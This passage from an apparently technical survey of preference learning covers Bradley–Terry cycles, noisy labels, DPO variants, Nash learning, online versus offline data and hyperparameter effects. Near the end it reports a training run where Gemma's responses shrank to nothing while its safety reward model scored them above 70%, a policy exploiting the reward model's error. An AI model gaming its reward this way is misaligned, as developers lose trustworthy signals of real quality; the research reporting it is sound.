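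Each response wins three of its six comparisons, so the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are all equal. As in the earlier example of cyclic preferences, the optimum for both RLHF and DPO is therefore the reference model. Equal scores predict an even split on every pair, but the annotators split two to one. This error is hard to detect from the loss, which averages 0.69 per label, because a model that predicted the correct splits would still average 0.64.

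If the three annotators ranked at random, the chance of a majority cycle would be 5.6%, because 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the chance of a cycle somewhere in the set approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The proof's constants match rankings drawn uniformly at random. Real annotators agree far more than random rankings would, and a cycle among poor responses does little harm if everyone agrees on the best one.

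### Noise, disagreement and context

Some inconsistency is label noise, as when a distracted annotator clicks the wrong button. If annotators prefer A with probability p and a label flips with probability ε, the recorded label favours A with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, this is 0.74. As long as ε is below one half, flips weaken a preference without reversing it, so enough repeated labels recover the majority's choice and remove any cycle that flips alone caused. Noise can still be harmful when each pair has only one label. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which a 10% increase in flipped labels reduced the win rate by 30%.

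Several losses correct for flipped labels. They differ from DPO in how strongly they push on a pair, given the probability that the policy's implicit rewards assign to the recorded label. The table shows this strength for ε = 0.1.

| Loss | Label's probability 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| cDPO | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| rDPO | 0.23 | 0.63 | 1.03 | 1.12 |
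| FA-DPO | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.07 |

Conservative DPO (cDPO) stops widening the gap once the policy assigns the label a probability of 90%. Robust DPO (rDPO) rescales the loss so that its average over noisy labels equals DPO's average over clean ones. FA-DPO, proposed by Xu, Ye and colleagues, gives almost no weight to labels that the policy assigns a very low probability. It also estimates a separate ε for each pair from the responses' lengths, probabilities and implicit rewards. If the estimate exceeds one half, FA-DPO can train on the reversed label.

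FA-DPO assumes that people's true preferences follow one Bradley–Terry model and that distraction or tampering causes any departures from it. A sincere minority preference can look just like a flipped label, and FA-DPO's correction would then suppress it.

Zhang and colleagues repair cycles directly. They keep a language model's most confident comparisons, mark the least confident ones in cycles as errors, and run DPO on the comparisons that contradict those errors. On one safety test, this raised Llama 2 7B's rate of safe responses from 57% to 68%, while a baseline that selected pairs by confidence alone reached 63%. In the Condorcet example, however, all three comparisons have the same two-to-one support, so confidence gives no reason to discard any particular one.

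That cycle comes from real disagreement, so more labels will not remove it. Three thousand annotators divided equally among the three rankings would produce the same cycle. The developer has to either decide how to combine the annotators' preferences or train different policies for different people.

Judgements can also depend on context. Raheja and Pochhi say cycles arise because different attributes dominate different comparisons. A single judge might choose A over B for accuracy, B over C for tone and C over A for brevity. Some context is easy to record, as in HH-RLHF, where annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, so a developer can train a separate reward model for each. But if the attribute that matters depends on which two responses the judge sees, scoring each response separately cannot represent the judgements.

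Binary labels are often not enough to tell which of these causes applies. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines one such ambiguity, in which a split vote may come from lasting differences between people or from people who had no clear preference but had to choose.

### What pooled labels recover

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, including the annotator's identity, the labelling criterion and random error. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to data with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a term taken from a voting rule that here means a response's average probability of winning against the others.

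At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For every response a, this means that

sum over b of σ(s_a − s_b) = sum over b of P(a ≻ b)

The right side is proportional to a's Borda count, and the left side is larger for responses with higher scores, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of uniformly chosen pairs and a model that can set every score freely. The loss also includes a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a minimum exists and does not change the argument.

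The Borda order can conflict with the majority even without a cycle. Suppose three annotators rank three responses A > B > C and two rank them B > C > A. A beats each of the other responses by three votes to two. But B wins seven of its ten comparisons and A only six, because everyone prefers B to C. A Bradley–Terry reward model therefore scores B highest.

The order learned from preference labels can also conflict with the average benefit to users. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot for college applicants that can mention Pell Grants, US government grants for low-income students. Suppose this information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users with low incomes and minus one point to the other 80%. Mentioning the grants is better by 1.2 points on average, but 80% of labels favour leaving them out. The two orders agree when the hidden context, here the user's income, acts like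 random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every response, unless that distribution is unusual.

Researchers trained reward models on HH-RLHF and checked how often each preferred a harmful response to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. The rate was 52.4% after training on the helpfulness labels, 3.7% after training on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% after training on both. They then trained a model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response. The distribution is wide when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Ranking responses by a very low percentile of this distribution reduced the rate to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary combined model.

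The Borda count also depends on which responses the developer samples. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO's implicit rewards follow a response's average chance of beating another drawn from the dataset's distribution. In the example with five annotators, A overtakes B when C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled responses, even though no annotator's preferences have changed. Unlimited data would not remove this effect.

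They estimated how common this is using 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, treating the answer options as responses and political groups as user types. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top option for 136. They estimated the rewards from survey answers, so the exercise shows that the problem occurs with real opinions but not how often it occurs with chatbot responses.

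### Why the average reward is out of reach

A developer might instead want to maximise the average reward across user types. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons are not in general enough to determine even the ranking of responses by average reward. Their result holds for any continuous preference model with at least two user types and two responses.

Suppose everyone in one population has a reward for A that is 0.48 points higher than for B. In a second population, 70% of people score A two points higher and 30% score B six points higher. If each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, 62% of labels favour A in both populations. But the average reward is higher for A in the first population and higher for B, by 0.4 points, in the second.

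Extra assumptions can avoid the impossibility. *The Sign Estimator* (El Gadarri, Aouad and Farias, 2025) replaces the usual logistic loss with a binary classification loss and reports that this recovers the order of average utilities "under mild assumptions". Since the two populations above produce identical labels, these assumptions must rule out at least one of them.

Information about annotators also helps. With two labels from the same person, Shirali and colleagues can estimate how much reward differences vary between people and partly correct DPO's loss. If every user type labels every pair, they can recover the average reward difference exactly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user whose reward difference between A and B is d prefers A with odds exp(d). The odds that all types prefer A, rather than all preferring B, are therefore the exponential of the sum of their differences, and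 that sum is the average times the number of types. A DPO loss on the unanimous pairs recovers the average if the implicit reward margin is multiplied by the number of types.

This wastes every pair on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, the waste is unavoidable for any loss that depends on the responses only through the policy's and reference model's probabilities. They tested the method on Llama 3 8B with three simulated user types: one preferred long text, one short and one medium-length. The policy's implicit rewards agreed with the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. A developer who can identify the types could avoid the waste by training a reward model for each, averaging their scores and relabelling the data.

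### Identifying types from pairs and triples

Training a policy for each type requires inferring the mixture of preferences in the population from the data. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that this mixture cannot be inferred from one pairwise label per person, however many people take part, but can be inferred if each person chooses from three responses.

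Suppose three responses have formality values of 1, 0 and −1. Half of the users gain two points of reward for each unit of formality, and the other half lose two. Users split evenly on every pair, just as they would if nobody cared about formality. But when they choose their favourite of the three, 44% pick the most formal, 44% the least formal and only 12% the one in between, instead of 33% each if nobody cared. An incomplete ranking is therefore enough to tell the two cases apart, since users don't need to rank the two responses they reject.

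The general theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics, has stronger conditions than the example suggests:

- Each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and choices follow the Plackett–Luce model.
- The features vary in every direction around zero.
- People's weights are independent of the responses they see.
- Very large weights are rare enough for the distribution's averages to determine it.

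Many varied pairs from the same person also suffice, but the number must grow with the number of features.

*MoPLEx* (2026) gives a less favourable result for mixtures of k Plackett–Luce models. Two different mixtures can produce the same rankings when each ranking has 2k − 1 or fewer responses, so distinguishing even two types requires rankings of at least four responses. The two results are compatible because Chidambaram and colleagues use known features to combine evidence from many different sets of three responses.

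The EM-DPO algorithm alternates between estimating which type each annotator belongs to and training one policy per type on labels weighted by those estimates. The experiment used three simulated personalities, two of which had exactly opposite preferences, and each simulated user gave one label. The table shows how often the best policy for each personality ranked test responses correctly.

| Method | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
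|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one policy | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with known types and more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

A single policy mostly follows the third personality because the two opposite ones nearly cancel. Choices among three options help the opposite pair, as the theory predicts, but each choice also carries more information than a pairwise label. The gap to the last row shows that finding the types with a finite dataset is much harder than identifying them in principle.

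### Nash learning and self-play

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the assumption that each response has a score. It trains a preference model that takes two responses as input and predicts which one a judge would prefer, so the model can represent a cycle. In a game between two policies, each maximises its win rate against the other, minus a penalty for KL divergence from the reference model. Without the penalty, the solution is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

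Suppose A beats B in 90% of comparisons, B beats C in 60% and C beats A in 60%. A has the highest average win rate, so a Bradley–Terry reward model gives it the highest reward, and RLHF with a weak KL penalty would produce it almost every time. A policy that always produced C would beat that RLHF policy in about 60% of comparisons. The Nash solution produces A and B one time in six each and C two times in three. A, B and C each win half of their comparisons against this mixture. When one response beats every other by a majority, as A does in the example with five annotators, the Nash solution always produces that response.

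Self-play methods aim for the same kind of policy by comparing the policy's own responses with each other. In SPO (2024), the policy generates several responses, a preference model compares them, and each response's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. As the policy improves, a response that beats only weak alternatives earns a smaller reward.

Neither approach settles disagreements between people. The preference model still learns from pooled labels, so without a KL penalty the Nash policy for the college applicants would never mention the grants.

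### Optimising win rate directly

In a simpler game, the opponent is fixed in advance and the policy maximises its win rate against it. If preferences are cyclic, the best policy depends on the opponent. In the Condorcet example, A is the best response to B, B to C and C to A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same policy is best against every opponent.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that all preference learning should be understood through win rate. They define win rate broadly, to include the average of any increasing function of the preference probability, and prove that it is the only evaluation that respects both the judges' preferences and how often a model produces each response. Their definition covers Nash learning, the ΨPO objective and, when the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF.

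Without a KL penalty, improving a win-rate objective improves win rate by definition. Lowering the DPO loss does not guarantee a higher win rate, partly because, as covered earlier, probability can move to bad responses outside the dataset. Fresh samples do not fully solve the problem, because the loss measures how well implicit rewards predict labels, not how often the policy wins. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate instead of loss.

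In practice, the win-rate methods fell short of their theoretical advantage. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters on two datasets, using a judge model to supply the labels and measure the results. They compared each method's win rate over the starting model with the rate predicted for its theoretical optimum. Fine-tuning on preferred responses came close to its prediction, as did DPO with a stronger KL penalty. RLHF fell well below its prediction, and replacing its reward model with the judge did not help.

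Further experiments covered 72 combinations of dataset, win-rate objective, preference model and KL penalty. Win rates ranged from 34% to 70%, and no objective was consistently best. How far training had reduced the loss predicted the win rate better than any design choice did, which suggests that optimisation is the main difficulty. The experiments used PPO on a small model, so the shortfall may be smaller with other optimisers or larger models.

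### The case for keeping a single score

Supporters of scalar rewards can reply that a score is a usable summary of preferences if cycles are rare. Scoring also takes fewer evaluations, since ranking eight responses requires eight scores but 28 pairwise comparisons.

The best measurements of intransitivity are of language models acting as judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) took four sets of three chatbots and had two OpenAI models compare the answers within each set to the same instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4.0 to 8.5% of instructions, and most often when the chatbots were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21 to 23%, not far below the 25% that coin tosses would produce. Both judges date from 2023, and these rates may not apply to newer models or to people.

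Xu, Ruis and colleagues found no cycles among 20 chatbots when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions. Bradley–Terry scores from a full tournament had a 96.4% rank correlation with the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which uses human votes, compared with 95.0% for win rates against one fixed opponent. Some of that advantage may arise because Chatbot Arena also uses Bradley–Terry scores. These results support using scores to rank whole models, but they are weaker support for using scores in training, where the reward model has to compare responses to a single prompt.

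Preferences without cycles can still fail to fit the Bradley–Terry model. If 60% of judges prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the model requires 78% to prefer A to C. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found preferences that broke this kind of consistency even where there was no cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that a mixture of several orderings often predicts a language model's held-out choices better than a single ordering.

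A more direct test is whether a pairwise model, which reads both responses together, predicts preferences better than a model that scores each response separately. Zhang and Ranganath trained both kinds. On OpenAssistant, where annotators had ranked the responses, the scoring model was more accurate (82.8% against 80.5%). On HH-RLHF, which mixes two labelling criteria, the pairwise model was more accurate (85.2% against 81.4%). The labels came from a judge model that also reads both responses together, which may favour the pairwise model.

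## Experiments that change where the compared responses come from

The theory so far takes the compared responses as given, but developers have to choose which model writes them, which pairs go into training, and whether the policy keeps writing new responses while it trains. These choices are separate, though people often lump them together as "better data".

*OffSeeker* (2026), which trains a language model to carry out long research tasks, combines all three choices. The fine-tuned model attempts each task several times before preference training starts. The developers score the attempts, pair each of the best two with each of the worst two, and keep a pair only if the chosen attempt scored higher, which gives about 21,000 pairs for DPO. The model wrote its own responses, the pairs come from the two ends of the ranking, and the developers add no new responses during training. The pairs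 never compare the best two attempts with each other, and they leave out the attempts ranked in between.

### The same loss on fixed and fresh responses

Offline training uses a fixed set of response pairs, while online training uses pairs that the policy has just generated. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) isolated this difference by using the IPO loss for both. An 11-billion-parameter model relabelled four public datasets in place of human judges: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and conversations from Chatbot Arena. In the offline runs, a policy with 770 million parameters trained directly on these labels. In the online runs, a preference model of the same size learned from the labels and then judged the policy's new responses, so these runs used no extra labels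 from the 11-billion-parameter model.

The team compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, because a policy that has moved further from that model may simply have been optimised more. At the same divergence, the online policies generally had higher win rates than the offline ones, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The lead was clearest on summarisation and helpfulness. The team tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for the offline policies but used only one setting for the online ones, so tuning does not explain the lead.

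Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations. To test coverage, they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained offline on them. Both runs used the same responses and comparisons, and therefore the same partial order, but in a different sequence. Shuffling removed most of the online advantage on every dataset except Chatbot Arena. Slight shuffling did no harm, so the pairs don't have to come from the exact current policy.

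Better responses did not help either. The team had the final online policy write both responses in each pair and the 11-billion-parameter judge label them. Offline training on these pairs produced a policy only slightly better than the SFT model and far worse than the policy that wrote the data. Pairs with one response from the SFT model worked better. This makes sense given the partial order, because comparing two responses that the starting policy would almost never write provides little information about the responses it does write.

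The results were more mixed when the team changed the loss and fine-tuned the policy on the better response of each pair. Online training still beat offline training except on Chatbot Arena, but training on the shuffled online data now worked about as well as online training. Coverage therefore explains more of the gap for this loss than for IPO. Larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap between online and offline training only slowly.

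The offline policies' implicit rewards ordered 60 to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly. The online policies ordered slightly under half correctly but wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, classification accuracy had little correlation with win rate. No policy, online or offline, ordered pairs of its own samples significantly better than chance.

### How fresh the responses need to be

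These experiments used small models and a simulated judge. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They varied how often the model generating responses received the policy's latest weights. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the responses, so even the offline data came from the model itself. In online DPO, the generator received new weights after every training step.

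The experiments on open-ended instructions used 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. The table shows scores on two chatbot benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for response length.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o |
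|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new weights every 5 steps | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On maths problems, where a program checked the answers, less frequent updates were enough. Offline DPO raised accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 47.4% to 53.7%. Updating the generator every 100 steps raised it to 58.9%, while online DPO and GRPO both scored between 58 and 59%. The standard errors were between 1 and 2 points, so the differences among the three methods that refresh their responses are too small to rank them.

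As the policy improves, its responses start to differ from those in the original comparisons. Refreshing the generator adds comparisons among these new responses, labeled by the reward model or answer checker.

### What comparisons of PPO with DPO measure

Comparing PPO with ordinary DPO changes the data as well as the algorithm, because only PPO samples new responses during training. This applies to the main comparisons in two 2024 studies, by Shusheng Xu and colleagues and by Ivison and colleagues. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) write in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that Xu's team found DPO more sensitive than PPO to a mismatch between the dataset and the model's original domain. They also cite the Ivison study among the evidence that DPO depends more on data quality.

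Tajwar and colleagues, also in 2024, studied when fresh samples help. According to Tang and colleagues, they found no clear advantage to online training when the offline data already covered the responses that the reward model scores highest, which are the ones the policy needs to learn.

A full comparison would run both algorithms on both kinds of data. Tang and colleagues left PPO out because there is no clear way to train it offline. But results from Lanchantin and colleagues partly separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the data for GRPO, which is based on PPO. On AlpacaEval, GRPO beats offline DPO by 22 points but trails online DPO by 8. On Arena-Hard, GRPO leads offline DPO by 16 points and online DPO by only 4. Most of GRPO's advantage over offline DPO therefore seems to come from fresh responses.

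This comparison still changes more than the loss, because GRPO learns from the scores of all the responses in a group, while DPO uses one pair. GRPO also has no value function, so the result may not carry over to PPO. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a theoretical case in which RLHF and offline DPO reach the same policy, but online DPO, which trains on fresh samples, reaches a better one.

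### Learning from pairs of weak responses

Responses written by other models can be much better or worse than the policy's own. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested whether pairs of weak responses can improve a stronger model. They removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. The remaining comparisons were useful even though the chosen responses were poor examples to imitate. DPO on the pairs raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.5, while fine-tuning the same model on the chosen responses alone lowered the score from 63.9 to 56.1.

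The effect was much larger in an artificial task. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Geng and colleagues trained it with DPO to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two, and the average rose to 81.1. Training with the preference reversed gave an average of 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings gave 6.1. When the preferred responses had more headings, the model extended that trend far beyond any response in the data. This is useful if the trend reflects real quality, but nobody had judged whether 81 headings were better than six.

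The main experiment used Tülu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. Its preference data contain responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters, and labelling them with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model but replaced the response pairs. A small model wrote every chosen response, an even smaller one wrote every rejected response, and no judge compared them. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K's maths problems and the average score over 11 benchmarks after DPO on each dataset.

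| Preference data | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 76.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 79.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 81.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 83.4 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 84.2 | 63.0 |

Training on the best small-model response pairs worked as well as training on the original data. Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen responses in those pairs, had about the same average score as the starting model but scored 63.1% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 31.2%, so the policy may have learned some maths from better examples. Better examples are less likely to explain the GSM8K gain from the smallest pair of models. The chosen responses came from a model that scored only 66.2%, yet training still raised the policy from 76.0% to 79.8%.

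Model size was also an imperfect label. GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based labels on 80.5% of the pairs from the two larger Qwen models in the table. Relabelling these pairs with GPT-4o gave an average of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size-based labels, so it was apparently enough for most comparisons to have the right direction.

Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, using GPT-4o's scores from 1 to 5 to measure the quality gap. Performance improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The exceptions were pairings in which the preferred response came from a 72-billion-parameter model and the other from a model with 32 or 14 billion. Training on these left the policy worse than before. During these runs, the policy became less likely to write either response.

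The missing comparisons may explain this result. The rejected responses in these pairs were probably better than most of what the policy wrote, but the data did not compare the two. DPO made the rejected responses less likely because each was paired with an even better one. Geng and colleagues likewise suspect that training suppressed good behaviour, though they did not test this explanation separately.

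### The quality of the chosen response

Pan and colleagues concluded that the quality of the chosen response matters most, which seems to conflict with delta learning. In their experiments, improving the chosen responses consistently helped, whether the rejected responses stayed fixed or improved by the same amount. Varying only the rejected responses made little difference.

Their theory assumes that each chosen response comes from a distribution π_w and each rejected response comes independently from a distribution π_l. If a pair contains responses a and b, the odds that a is the chosen one are

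[π_w(a) / π_l(a)] / [π_w(b) / π_l(b)]

These are Bradley–Terry odds in which the score of a response is log(π_w/π_l). The policy that minimises the DPO loss is therefore proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × [π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x)]^(1/β)

If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, this formula gives π_w, so DPO only reproduces the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that DPO is unlikely to produce responses much better than the chosen ones.

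But the same formula also allows delta learning. Suppose responses can be good, middling or poor, and the chosen and rejected responses both come from models weaker than the reference model:

| Source | Good | Middling | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Chosen responses | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Rejected responses | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Policy after DPO, β = 1 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
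| Policy after DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

Imitating the chosen responses would make the policy worse, but DPO improves it because good responses are 1.5 times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones. A smaller β strengthens the effect. The example assumes unlimited data and a policy that can represent any distribution, so it shows only that the two theories are compatible.

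The experiments also overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Geng and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response mattered while it was below the policy's own level but made little difference above it. They also found that widening an already large gap added nothing, which fits Pan and colleagues' result for rejected responses. The gain from improving both responses at a constant gap is harder to reconcile, but it would fit if the chosen responses started below the policy's level. Testing this would require varying quality and gap independently for one policy. The 21 Qwen pairings do not fully do this, because a stronger chosen response allows a wider gap.

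Pan and colleagues also prove that a DPO step does not change the probability of a response that never appears in the comparisons, but this result does not hold when responses share parameters. The earlier simulations of unseen responses showed this, and the policy that learned to write 81 headings is another counterexample.

They also show that a half-online version of DPO, in which the chosen responses are fixed and the current policy generates the rejected ones, essentially reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. At the start of training, every pair has the same weight, and the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own samples. The rejected responses therefore contribute nothing to the update on average, leaving only the term that raises the probability of the chosen ones. Online DPO as Lanchantin and colleagues ran it is different because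 the policy generates both responses and can learn from the contrast between them.

### Filtering existing comparisons

Developers can also select from pairs that already exist. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared five public datasets: TuluDPO (the Tülu 3 pairs), UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, Code-Preference-Pairs and a mixture named ORPO after the loss. They trained eight models on each dataset with the same settings and averaged each model's scores across 14 benchmarks. Among the five datasets, TuluDPO gave the best average for every model.

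A separate reward model agreed with the recorded preference in only 70 to 80% of pairs in every dataset except Code-Preference-Pairs. HelpSteer's reward differences clustered near zero, and training on it gave small gains at best. This fits the finding that pairs need a clear gap in quality.

The team then built a new mixture, UltraMix. They kept a pair if its prompt was well written and not very easy, and if its chosen response had a higher reward than the rejected one and a reasonably high reward for its dataset. Removing duplicates left 170,000 pairs. They later added 17,000 pairs on maths and coding and 3,000 on information seeking and reasoning. The final mixture has 190,000 pairs and is 30% smaller than TuluDPO.

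| Model | Before DPO | TuluDPO | UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | UltraMix, 190,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 | 54.0 | 54.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.6 | 59.6 | 60.5 | 62.1 |

The final mixture beat TuluDPO on all eight models, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. The quality filter is probably not the only reason. The mixture also changes the sources and the balance of topics, and the team chose the later additions after seeing where the first version did badly on the same benchmarks. For Llama, that first version led TuluDPO by only 0.2 points.

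Removing pairs whose labels conflict with the reward model's scores makes the remaining comparisons more consistent with that model. Like the earlier corrections for flipped labels, it may also suppress sincere preferences. Gains on maths, coding and knowledge benchmarks do not show how often this happened.

### Choosing prompts by preference variance

*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) selects prompts instead of individual pairs. For each prompt, the model writes five responses and a reward model scores them. The scores give a Bradley–Terry probability that one response in a pair beats the other. Preference variance is the variance of these probabilities over all pairs, with each pair counted in both orders. It is zero if all responses score the same and approaches 0.25 if every pair has a clear winner.

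Preference variance therefore measures how much of the order among the five responses is clear. If four responses have equal scores and the fifth is far worse, only four of the ten pairs have a clear winner and the variance is about 0.1. Choosing prompts by the largest gap between any two responses would treat this case the same as five widely separated responses. Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a prompt's DPO gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. This bound guarantees that low-variance prompts produce small updates, but not that high-variance prompts produce large or useful ones.

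Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct on half of the prompts in UltraFeedback or in a set of Chatbot Arena conversations. For each prompt, the response the reward model scored highest was the chosen one and the response it scored lowest was the rejected one, so training used one comparison from each order. On AlpacaEval 2.0 with length correction, models trained on the high-variance half scored 0.2 to 3.4 points higher than models trained on a random half. On two further datasets, they scored 0.4 to 2.1 points higher than models trained on the half with the largest reward gaps.

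The most striking result came from UltraFeedback's original labels, which the paper calls human although GPT-4 supplied them. Training Llama on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave a length-corrected win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset and 24.8% before training. The corresponding Arena-Hard scores were 30.3%, 28.8% and 21.3%. Without a comparison to a random 10%, the effect of selecting by variance cannot be separated from the effect of training on less data. The method could reduce labelling costs, but it still requires generating and scoring five responses for every candidate prompt.

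### Active selection during training

The choice of prompts and response pairs may matter less when the policy keeps generating new responses. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection with an active method in online DPO. The active method first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses vary most, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The experiments used four models with up to 7 billion parameters, prompts from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and several reward models and GPT-5 models as judges.

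On harmlessness, the team tested three models with four judges and repeated each run three times. Active and random selection each had the higher average win rate in six of the 12 model-judge combinations. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection won for all three models, by 3 to 19 points, although active selection did slightly better on general benchmarks. Active selection took 20 times as long per round, 181 seconds compared with 9.

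The active method's rule for choosing pairs may be part of the problem. A large difference in implicit reward means that the policy already ranks one response well above the other. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, so training on such a pair barely changes the policy unless the judge prefers the lower-ranked response. Oh and colleagues tested only this active method, so others might do better. Their result does not contradict the work on preference variance, which used a separate reward model to select prompts and trained on a fixed dataset.

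Active selection did help in some unstable runs. When Gemma 2B was trained with Beaver, a reward model for safety, random selection lowered its average benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points, with very large differences between runs, while active selection left it almost unchanged. In one such collapse, Gemma's average response length fell from 206 characters to zero by step 500, yet its win rate as scored by Beaver rose above 70%. Annotators are unlikely to have compared many empty responses with real ones, so Beaver was probably extrapolating when it scored them, and the policy learned to exploit its mistake.

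## Experiments on tuning and implementation details

Two teams can run the same loss on the same preference pairs and still get very different policies. They may choose different values for β and for the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. Their software can also differ in many smaller details. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of β and the learning rate by running DPO many times on Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

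Each run made one pass over about 259,000 pairs from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a public dataset from the developers of the Olmo models. The team trained all five model sizes with the same nine combinations of learning rate (1, 2 or 4 millionths) and β (0.01, 0.02 or 0.04), and each size also had between one and nine further combinations of its own. The team then scored the trained models on 11 benchmarks. Four are chat benchmarks, where another language model judges the responses. The other seven are static benchmarks, which have fixed answers or rules and cover science, maths, common sense, truthfulness and instruction following.

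### How far two settings can move the result

One of the chat benchmarks gives each model an Elo rating. Elo ratings are Bradley–Terry scores multiplied by about 174, so a lead of d points means a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). The table shows the gaps for the 4-billion-parameter model, and its last row follows from the other two.

| Comparison | Elo gap | Win probability |
|---|---|---|
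| Best DPO setting against the worst | 295 | 84.5% |
| Best DPO setting against the SFT model | 176 | 73.3% |
| SFT model against the worst DPO setting | 119 | 66.5% |

The choice of settings therefore matters more here than whether to run DPO at all, and bad settings leave the model worse than it was before DPO. The 16 combinations behind these figures cover only an eightfold range of each setting. Mahadik and colleagues trained each combination once, so small differences between neighbouring settings may be due to chance, but a gap of 295 points is unlikely to be.

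### Why the lowest loss can pick a poor policy

Picking the policy with the lowest DPO loss on held-out preference pairs was an unreliable way to choose between settings when Mahadik and colleagues tested it with 1,300 pairs. They measured normalised regret, which is 0 for the best setting in the grid and 1 for the worst. Mean regret was 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the static ones. For the smallest model, the method picked the worst setting for chat.

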